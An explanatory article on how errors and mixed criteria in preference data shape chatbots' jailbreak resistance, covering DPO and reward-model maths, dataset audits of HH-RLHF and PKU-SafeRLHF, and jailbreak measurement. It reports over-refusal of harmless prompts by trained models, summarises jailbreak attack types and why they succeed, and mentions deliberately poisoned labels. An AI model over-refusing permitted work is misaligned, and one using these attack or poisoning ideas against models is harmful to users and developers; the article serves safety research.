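# How the Quality and Labelling of Preference Data Affect Chatbots' Resistance to Jailbreaks

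## What are preference data and jailbreaks, and how are they connected?

Preference data are records of which of two responses to the same prompt someone judged to be better. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use them late in training, after a language model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. They use the data to help make the model useful and to teach it to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained chatbot give a harmful answer it would otherwise refuse. Because a chatbot learns what to refuse partly from people's judgements, errors and gaps in those judgements may lead to errors and gaps in what it refuses.

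### From one judgement to a trained chatbot

Suppose a user asks how to secretly read a partner's private messages. The model produces two responses. One gives instructions, and the other declines and suggests talking to the partner. An annotator, a person who labels responses, picks the refusal. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form one preference pair. The pair does not record why the annotator chose the refusal or how close the decision was.

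Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual route from such pairs to a chatbot and then propose a shorter one. Both rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns scores into the chance of winning a comparison. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. The probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is then

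$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. With no gap, either response is equally likely to win; a gap of 1 gives the better one a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

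Nobody observes $r$ directly, so the developer trains a reward model to estimate it. This is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

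For the pair about private messages, this loss is close to zero if the refusal scores well above the instructions, and large if the instructions score higher.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

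Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about RLHF: the chatbot that best balances reward against the penalty has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

That is, it multiplies the probability of each response under the starting model by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving this equation for $r$ expresses the reward through the chatbot's own probabilities. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the gap. The result is a loss that needs only the pairs and two copies of the language model. It gives each response a score $g$, which measures how much more likely the response has become since this stage of training began:

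$$g(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The loss then has the same form as the reward model's, with $g$ in place of the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(g(x,y_w) - g(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

- $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset, and $x$, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.
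- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this stage.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how tightly training holds the chatbot to the reference model; a larger value keeps it closer.
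- $\sigma$ is the logistic function again, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Minimising the loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline for both.

According to the formula for the best chatbot, training multiplies the probability of a harmful response by a small factor that is never zero, so the response becomes rare but stays possible. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if a response's reward is half a point below another's, training divides its probability relative to the other's by about 150. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, so their good results aren't evidence about resistance to jailbreaks.

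### Why safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt by submitting a modified version of it. Broad types of attack include translating or encoding the request, framing it as fiction or role-play, putting demonstrations in the prompt, using persuasion, using text found by automated search, rephrasing repeatedly, and working up to the harmful request gradually over a conversation.

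Wei and colleagues give two reasons why such attacks succeed. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker writes a prompt on which refusing would go against the first two aims. The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns from far more varied text before safety training than during it, so it can understand and answer kinds of input that safety training never covered. On those inputs, it follows the request without applying what it learned about refusing.

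The researchers built attacks from each idea and tested them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the prompts tested, including all 32 in a set drawn from the companies' own safety testing. When they kept the form of an attack but removed the part that conflicted with refusing, GPT-4 stopped complying, which supports the first explanation. These results are evidence that both weaknesses existed. But the researchers tested finished commercial models and changed no training data, so the experiments cannot show which preference pairs, if any, were responsible. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and said the causes of these failures were insufficiently understood.

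Both explanations nonetheless suggest a role for preference data. Pairs that reward compliance and pairs that reward refusal feed the same reward model or the same DPO loss, so their balance helps determine whether a chatbot complies or refuses when the two aims conflict. The prompts in the pairs also help determine the range of inputs that safety training covers. Wei and colleagues doubt that more of the same training would be enough. They argue that scaling up leaves the conflict between objectives in place and may widen the gap between the inputs models can handle and those that safety training covers.

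### Four ways a preference dataset can go wrong

*Random mislabelling* is the simplest fault. An annotator misreads a response or clicks the wrong button, and so marks the instructions for reading the partner's messages as chosen. The share of pairs with swapped labels is the flip rate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, random flips shrink the reward gap before they reverse it. If careful annotators would pick the refusal 95% of the time and a random fifth of the labels are flipped, the refusal is still marked as chosen in 77% of comparisons. The fitted gap falls from 2.9 to 1.2, but the refusal keeps the higher reward.

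That calculation assumes many comparisons of similar responses. A single swapped pair can affect training more than a correct one, because DPO gives more weight to pairs whose labels contradict the chatbot's current ranking. Rafailov and colleagues deliberately included this weighting, and in their experiments a version without it could make the model degenerate. As a side effect, once the chatbot favours a refusal by a gap of 3 on the scale of the loss, the formula gives a correctly labelled pair a weight of about 0.05 and a swapped copy of it about 0.95.

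*Labels made under different criteria* can conflict without any of them being mistaken. One annotator may be told to pick the more helpful response and another the less harmful one. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset from 2022, has a part labelled in each way. For the private-messages prompt, the first annotator can reasonably choose the response that gives instructions, and the second the refusal. The criterion is hidden context, because it influenced the label but isn't given to the model that learns from the label. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one reward underlies all the choices, but here there are two. If 60% of the labels on such prompts come from people judging helpfulness, the fitted reward will favour the harmful answer.

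*Correctly labelled but uninformative pairs* provide little information about the boundary between safe and harmful answers. Both responses may be refusals that differ only in politeness, or the chatbot may already rank them correctly by a wide margin, so the pair has almost no weight in training. A correctly labelled dataset made up entirely of plainly worded harmful requests also provides no direct training on disguised ones, which is the gap that mismatched generalization describes.

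*Deliberately false labels* come from someone who wants the trained chatbot to misbehave. A single false label looks just like an annotator's mistake. But random mistakes affect training in different ways and partly cancel out, while an attacker can choose which pairs to mislabel so that the effects add up.

A dataset can have all four faults at once. When the harmful response in a pair is marked as chosen, that pair alone doesn't show whether the cause was a slip, a judgement about helpfulness or sabotage. The cause matters because each fault needs a different remedy. For example, relabelling corrects a slip but doesn't help if the dataset lacks the right prompts.

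### Measuring resistance to jailbreaks

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that a judge marks as having produced a harmful answer. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another AI model. Many papers count requests instead of attempts, and a request counts as broken if any of several attempts works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice affects the measured rate. If each independent attempt has probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, and a 98% chance in 392 attempts.

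The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own method and 31% for a rival on the same Llama 2 model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Huang's method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the rival had one. In a separate experiment, Chouldechova's team asked a smaller Llama 2 model each of 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times without a jailbreak, using a setting that makes its output highly variable. At least one response passed the judge for 83% of the questions.

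Attack sets also differ in the requests they contain, and some of those 160 questions were not harmful. Of the ten on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were fine. Answering the harmless questions makes a model look less safe than it is. Even with a good attack set, results depend on the settings of each attack, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting the gap between the best result and the average over all settings tested.

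The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the responses in three ways. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages had a 96.0% success rate when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when an AI judge also assessed whether the response was specific and convincing. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but gave no help.

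The third judge in that study, a classifier, scored the same attacks at 62.7%. It was trained on human preference pairs covering helpfulness and harmlessness, so faults in preference data can affect the measurement as well as the model under test.

Using the same judge throughout does not guarantee a fair comparison, because its errors can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful answers to half of the attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, it catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The measured rates of harmful answers are therefore 46% and 60%, although the true rate is 50% for both. A researcher who sees a drop of this size after cleaning a dataset and retraining a model could be measuring a change in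 writing style that the judge handles differently. Comparisons between papers are weaker still, because the requests, attempts and judges also differ. Sounder evidence comes from experiments that change only the data and check the judge's errors for each model.

A model can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything, so researchers also need to report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a document on the model's safety tests, reports over-refusal alongside results for plain harmful requests, which are an easier test than jailbreaks. Without standing instructions from the developer, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website, the rate of harmless responses to harmful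 requests rose to 99.53%, while over-refusal rose to only 0.34%.

### How developers train and protect chatbots in 2026

Human preference pairs are now one of several inputs to chatbot training. Anthropic hires crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", trains on some text generated by other models, and steers the model towards a constitution, its written statement of the values Claude should have. The card gives no quantities for any of these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training summary for the version that followed in November. AI labellers can also produce preference pairs from a written rubric, a practice Rafailov and colleagues described in 2023.

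OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) emphasizes reasoning more. The company uses reinforcement learning to train its models to think before they answer, and says that this helps them follow its written policies and resist attempts to get around them. It also trains them against attacks generated by other AI models. On its tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Such gaps between generations need careful interpretation, because the prompts in the system card's fixed attack sets came from attacker models that had designed them to defeat OpenAI's earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. The new model's high scores are more informative than the gap, because half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data.

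Developers place separate filters around the trained model, usually classifiers that check its inputs and outputs. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model; according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that allow the company to offer it to everyone. Filters over-refuse too. In its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had tuned Fable's filters conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. By August, the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

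Filters make it harder to tell how much of a chatbot's resistance to jailbreaks comes from its preference data. According to Anthropic, when the testing company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 200 harmful or dual-use questions, the attacker got useful information on two. The test was run on the product with its safeguards on, so the result does not separate the model's own refusals from blocks by the filters. OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests with the production filters switched off. Those scores are a closer measure of what preference data can influence, but they also reflect every other part of training.

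## How much published safety data is mislabelled?

Estimates of the error rate in public safety datasets range from about 4% of labels to more than 80% of chosen responses. They vary this much mostly because researchers count different things as errors. Some check whether responses marked safe are safe. Others check whether the chosen response in a preference pair is harmful, which it can be even when the annotator correctly picked the better one. All the estimates concern published data. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), the developers of most leading models do not disclose their preference pairs, so outsiders cannot audit them.

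### Comparing each label with its neighbours

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, searched eleven datasets for wrong labels without paying people to relabel everything. Seven datasets came from a large collection of online comments and four from conversations with chatbots. Each item had one label, harmless or harmful, so the researchers were checking labels on single texts, not preferences between two responses.

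Their method assumes that texts with similar meanings usually have the same true label. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, and similar texts get similar numbers, so a computer can find each item's nearest neighbours. If neighbours share a true label, any disagreement between their recorded labels comes from an error. Suppose that annotators mislabel a fraction $e$ of items, at random and equally often in both directions. The recorded labels of two neighbours then agree with probability

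$$(1-e)^2 + e^2,$$

because the annotators got either both right or both wrong. If 82% of neighbours agree, the error rate is 10%, provided that most labels are right.

In real data, annotators may label harmful items harmless more often than they label harmless items harmful, and nobody knows the true share of harmful items. Zhu and colleagues therefore counted how often each combination of labels occurred among an item and its two nearest neighbours. They then searched for the two error rates and the share of harmful items that best reproduced these counts.

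To find individual labels that may be wrong, the algorithm compares each item's label with those of its neighbours. A "harmless" label among mostly "harmful" neighbours gets a low score. The algorithm then relabels some of the lowest-scoring items, and the estimated error rates help determine how many. The results for the four chatbot datasets are below.

| Dataset | What the labels describe | Labels detected as wrong |
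|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, with each pair split into a "harmless" and a "harmful" item | 15.11% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | Conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers | 12.36% |
| BeaverTails | Single responses, marked safe or unsafe | 6.96% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Single responses, marked safe or unsafe | 4.46% |

People checked only some of these detections. In the main human check, Zhu and colleagues had in-house annotators reread 1,000 online comments that the algorithm had flagged as mislabelled and 1,000 that it had not. The annotators agreed that 415 of the flagged comments were mislabelled and found 189 errors among the unflagged ones. The researchers describe this as a hit rate of 68.71%, since the algorithm had caught 415 of the 604 errors. But flagged comments made up half of the sample and only 4.82% of the dataset. After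 correcting for that, the results imply that the annotators would dispute about 20% of all labels in the dataset, and that the algorithm had caught only about a tenth of those.

In that test, more than half of the algorithm's flags were false alarms, and it missed most of the disputed labels. The result may not apply to chatbot conversations, but it is a reason not to treat the share of labels it flags as the true error rate. Another reason is that the algorithm itself estimated error rates of 15% for one class and 11% for the other in BeaverTails, well above the 6.96% of labels it changed.

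Some of the corrections to chatbot data are clearly right. One BeaverTails response was labelled "unsafe" even though it told the user that there was no legal way to hack a shop for free books. Other corrections are debatable, such as relabelling instructions for siphoning petrol from "unsafe" to "safe".

The Red-Team figure also depends on how Zhu and colleagues prepared the data. The original scores applied to whole conversations, but the researchers also split the conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange its conversation's label. In one flagged item, a user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help. The "harmful" label probably came from something later in the conversation, so the original annotator may not have made a mistake.

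### What HH-RLHF contains

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports a manual audit of HH-RLHF, a dataset that developers had already used to train more than 200 publicly listed models. About 73% of its 160,800 training pairs belong to the helpfulness part.

For the helpfulness part, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful of two responses, considering quality, completeness and accuracy. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two, without considering anything else. Anthropic gave them no definition of harm because it wanted varied data. The resulting prompts range from requests for help with violent crime to a question about whether time only flows forward, and they are not labelled by severity.

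The two parts also cover different subjects. Helpfulness conversations are often about cooking, history or holidays, while harmlessness conversations are often about piracy, drugs or insults. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness part, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness part. A model could therefore learn to associate some groups of people with refusing.

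The researchers then took a random tenth of the harmlessness part, about 4,200 conversations that crowdworkers had chosen as the less harmful ones, and asked whether each was acceptable in its own right:

- *Acceptable*, 11.8%: the model refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful and offered advice.
- *Unhelpful*, 44.5%: the model did no harm because it failed to answer. It produced nonsense, repeated the question, asked for more information or did not understand.
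- *Harmful*, 43.7%: the model answered the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions about a minority, and the alternative was worse.

The researchers did this labelling themselves and read most conversations only once. When they labelled 400 of them a second time, Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given the sizes of the categories, that means the two labels matched for about 70% of the conversations. The totals were similar, with 162 harmful conversations in one reading and 170 in the other, so the overall proportions are more reliable than the label on any one conversation.

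### How a correct choice can reward a harmful answer

An annotator who has to choose between two harmful responses will choose a harmful one even if they follow the instructions perfectly. The label is relative, because it only ranks one response against the other. An absolute label would mark each response as safe or unsafe on its own.

In the earlier example of the user who wants to read a partner's private messages, suppose full instructions have a harmlessness reward of −3, vague hints −1 and a refusal 2. If an annotator compares the instructions with the hints, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the hints an 88% chance of being chosen. That label would be correct, but it would be a mistake to take "chosen" to mean "harmless". Chehbouni and colleagues call this the illusion of choice, since the annotator had no good answer to pick.

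The damage such a pair does depends on the rest of the data and on the training method. A reward model learns from the pair only that hints should score above instructions. If other pairs place refusals above hints, the reward model can still learn the whole order, and RLHF will then favour refusing. But if only about one in eight chosen responses is a proper refusal or a useful warning, the reward model has much less evidence about how to score refusals.

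DPO does not necessarily make the harmful chosen response more common, because it can widen the gap between the two responses by lowering the probability of both and lowering that of the rejected one much more. The risk is more direct if the developer first trains the chatbot to imitate the chosen responses, as Chehbouni and colleagues did in their own experiment, following the procedure of Rafailov and colleagues. That step uses the vague hints as an example of how to answer.

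Some datasets include both safety labels and rankings. For *BeaverTails* (2023), annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe, then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer can therefore see when the less harmful response is still unsafe. The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF provides only the ranking.

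### What models learned from HH-RLHF

To see what models learn from HH-RLHF, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on it. They picked older models without extensive safety training so that they could attribute any refusals to the dataset. For each model, they trained one version on the helpfulness part alone, one on the full dataset and one on a filtered dataset, which left out every pair whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

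The researchers trained each version to imitate the chosen responses and then applied DPO. They tested each version on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and collected 25 responses to each prompt.

| Model | Training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.10% | 0.08% |
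| GPT-2 Large | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 23.18% | 49.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.08% | 1.40% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.17% | 39.34% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.13% | 0.98% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.41% | 59.30% |

All three models refused far more often after training on the full dataset, even though so many of its chosen responses were harmful. They also refused 16% to 34% of the safe prompts. The fully trained GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Without the identity terms, GPT-2 and OPT refused fewer safe prompts, but also fewer unsafe ones.

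The refusal counts are rough, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which models also use when they apologise for not understanding. When asked how to terminate a contract, the fully trained Pythia apologised and asked the user to repeat the question, while the version trained on helpfulness alone answered it. Chehbouni and colleagues suggest that the models picked up this habit from the many unhelpful responses marked as chosen. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing those responses and retraining.

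In a second test, which did not depend on refusal phrases, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of toxic texts to continue, and a classifier scored the results. With helpfulness data alone, GPT-2 produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts for 54% of the openings. With the full dataset, that share fell to 16%. It fell less for the other two models.

The experiment is limited evidence about jailbreaks. The models were small and old even at the time, and XSTest contains plain requests without attempts to get round a refusal. The comparison also adds or removes the whole harmlessness part, so it cannot separate the effect of the bad labels from that of the good ones.

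### Why the two estimates for the same data differ

Zhu and colleagues detected errors in 15.11% of the labels in Anthropic Harmless. Chehbouni and colleagues instead assessed whether the chosen conversations in the same data were harmful, and judged 43.7% harmful and only 11.8% acceptable.

The larger figure, 43.7%, covers only chosen conversations. Zhu and colleagues split each pair, so half of their items were rejected conversations, which they labelled "harmful". If 43.7% of the chosen conversations are harmful, only about 22% of all the labels are wrong, before counting any rejected conversations that were in fact harmless. The teams also treated confused or nonsensical replies differently. Such replies do no harm, so "harmless" is a correct label for them, but Chehbouni and colleagues did not consider them acceptable.

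The neighbour method probably explains part of the remaining gap between 22% and 15%. The two conversations in a pair usually differ only in their last response, so a conversation's nearest neighbour may well be the other half of its pair. Splitting the pair always gives the two opposite labels, even if both are harmful. This breaks the method's assumption that neighbours share a label and that disagreement reveals an error.

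The results from before cleaning fit this explanation. By the algorithm's estimate, truly harmless and truly harmful items were equally likely to be labelled "harmless", as if the labels had been assigned at random. Small language models trained on these labels reached about 50% accuracy on held-out items, which is no better than guessing. Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the splitting. After the algorithm had changed 15.11% of the labels, it still estimated an error rate of about 23%, so the 15.11% is not an estimate of all the errors.

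Neither figure is a flip rate, because neither team counted how often the annotator should have chosen the other response.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

The newest audit of HH-RLHF, in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring a flip rate. It used an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare each pair examined with a similar pair that seemed to contradict it. Among randomly selected pairs, the judge found fault with 14.9% in the training set and 18.4% in the test set. Among pairs that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious, the rates were 32.4% in the training set and 31.5% in the test set.

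These rates depend heavily on the judge. When the researchers repeated the test-set audit with two more AI models, all three gave the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs. Gemini reported 191 errors, but at least two of the models agreed on 118 and all three on 38. The models differed mainly in their confidence threshold for calling a label wrong. Whether a label is right also depends on the policy. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a health company that wants its chatbot to explain general wellness but not to diagnose. Some answers would be safe under that policy but unsafe under a blanket ban on medical advice.

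Song and colleagues have some evidence that the labels the judge faulted are wrong. They trained a model on the dataset with DPO and checked whether it learned to rank the responses as labelled. It did so for 71% of the pairs in a clean comparison set but only 41% of the pairs the judge had faulted, so it tended to learn the opposite of those labels. They caution that the judge and the trained model may share the same preferences, and they collected no new human labels.

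The 14.9% also covers both the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. The faults include pairs where the annotator preferred harmful instructions to a refusal. That preference is a mistake in the harmlessness part but can be correct in the helpfulness part.

Work on newer general-purpose datasets is less informative about safety. *When Data is the Algorithm* covers five of them, including UltraFeedback and TuluDPO, and uses a reward model to check whether the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. This can reveal doubtful pairs across a large collection, but the scores reflect general quality and any faults in the reward model's training data.

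In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to give each response an absolute label, safe or unsafe, in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. The model labelled 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF safe. They kept only the pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which were 11.8% of the total.

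Kumar and colleagues describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as effectively inverted, but their own counts suggest otherwise. The shares they report for chosen responses, rejected responses and retained pairs are enough to calculate all four combinations by subtraction.

| Verdict of the AI judge | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, single-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
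| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

In PKU-SafeRLHF, only about 0.3% of pairs favour an unsafe response over a safe one. Nearly all the unsafe chosen responses come from pairs in which both were unsafe. In such pairs, annotators can correctly recognise a response as unsafe and still have to choose it because the other is worse. This pattern fits the low error rate of 4.46% that Zhu and colleagues detected in the dataset's safe and unsafe labels.

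HH-RLHF has the opposite pattern. The 49,388 pairs outnumber the entire harmlessness part, so many must come from the helpfulness part, where both responses are usually harmless answers to ordinary questions. These pairs are not mislabelled, but they provide little information about when to refuse. In nearly a fifth of the pairs with exactly one unsafe response, the unsafe response was labelled as preferred, compared with about 2% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Some of these HH-RLHF labels may correctly reflect which response was more helpful.

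GPT-4o-mini matched human verdicts on 93% of 200 responses to other safety tests, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it missed harm that humans had identified. The true shares of unsafe responses may therefore be somewhat higher than the table shows. Kumar and colleagues trained their models only on cleaned data, so they did not measure whether the discarded pairs would have made the models easier to jailbreak.

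## Does mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels make jailbreaks easier?

Mixing the two kinds of label can lead a reward model to score jailbroken answers above refusals, at least when the data do not show which criterion each annotator used. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) provide the main evidence in *Distributional Preference Learning*, with a mathematical proof and an experiment on HH-RLHF. Their reward model trained on mixed labels scored the jailbroken answer higher in about a quarter of the test pairs. But they altered the dataset first and did not train a chatbot, so the result may not apply fully to the original data or to real products.

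### How a reward model counts votes

In HH-RLHF, the hidden context is the annotator's instruction to judge either helpfulness or harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include differences in annotators' values and lapses in their judgement. Even people with the same instructions can apply different criteria. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) lists disagreements about tone and degree of harm as sources of unreliable labels.

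Suppose that an annotator with hidden context $z$ gives response $y$ the value $u(y,z)$ and picks whichever response they value more. The reward model has no access to $z$. From a large set of labels, it can learn only how often one response beats another across all annotators:

$$p(y \succ y') = \Pr_z\big[u(y,z) > u(y',z)\big],$$

with ties counting as half a win. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning turns these frequencies into a ranking by Borda count, a rule that some elections also use. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating the alternatives. If a prompt has $n$ possible responses, then

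$$BC(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'} p(y \succ y'),$$

where the sum includes $y$ itself as half a win. According to the theorem, one response gets a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

The proof looks at the minimum of the reward model's loss, where no small change to any reward can reduce the loss further. For the fitted reward $\hat r$, this requires that every response $y$ satisfies

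$$\sum_{y'} \sigma\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y')\big) = n \cdot BC(y).$$

The left side is the number of wins the fitted rewards predict for $y$, and the right side is the number in the data. The left side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, spread evenly over every possible pair of responses, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any reward. (If the loss has no minimum, a small penalty on large rewards creates one, and the result still holds.) Real datasets do not meet these conditions. Annotators for HH-RLHF saw only two responses at each step of a conversation, so a reward model has to fill in the missing comparisons from similar prompts. The theorem describes a tendency of the method and can't be used to predict the reward of a particular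 response. Under the same assumptions, the ranking also holds for DPO, whose loss has the same form.

### A refusal, a harmful answer and gibberish

In a simple example, a chatbot can respond to a harmful request with a harmful answer, a refusal or gibberish. Annotators judging helpfulness rank the harmful answer first, the refusal second and gibberish last. Those judging harmlessness rank the refusal first, gibberish second and the harmful answer last. The table gives the Borda counts for three shares of helpfulness labels.

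| Response | 50% helpfulness labels | 60% | 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Harmful answer | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Gibberish | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

When 73% of the labels concern helpfulness, the harmful answer beats the refusal 73% of the time and gibberish 73% of the time. Each response also gets half a win for the comparison with itself, so the harmful answer scores $(0.73 + 0.73 + 0.5)/3 = 0.65$. The refusal beats the harmful answer only 27% of the time but always beats gibberish, so it scores $(0.27 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.59$. If a share $h$ of the labels concerns helpfulness, the harmful answer scores $(0.5 + 2h)/3$ and the refusal $(2.5 - h)/3$, so the harmful answer scores higher once $h$ exceeds two thirds.

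If annotators compared only the refusal and the harmful answer, the threshold would be one half, so 60% helpfulness labels would favour the harmful answer. Adding gibberish raises the threshold because both groups rank it below the refusal, which gives the refusal extra wins. If the third response instead offered vague hints that both groups ranked between the other two, the threshold would return to one half. Whether a refusal ranks above a harmful answer can therefore depend on what else the annotators saw, even if their opinions of those two responses stay the same.

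Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the 73% case gives rewards of about 2.0 for the harmful answer, 1.7 for the refusal and 0 for gibberish. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula for the best chatbot multiplies the probability of the harmful answer, relative to the refusal, by about 22, even though their rewards differ by only 0.3.

These numbers are an illustration, not a prediction for HH-RLHF. About 73% of its labels concern helpfulness, but Anthropic's annotators applied the two criteria to different prompts, so a typical harmful request in the dataset has only a harmlessness label.

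### What a vote count leaves out

A comparison records which response an annotator preferred, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises American students on university applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but a minority needs that information to afford a degree. Averaging the value to all users would favour mentioning the grant, whereas the Borda count favours leaving it out. Similarly, many mild preferences for a detailed harmful answer can outweigh a smaller number of serious objections.

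A better algorithm could not recover the missing information from comparisons alone. The researchers prove this with two responses, A and B, and two equally large groups of people. In one case, the first group values B three points more than A and the second values it one point less, so B is better on average. In the other, the first group values B one point more and the second values it three points less, so B is worse on average. Both cases produce the same labels, split evenly between A and B, so any algorithm must rank the responses the same way in both cases and be wrong in one.

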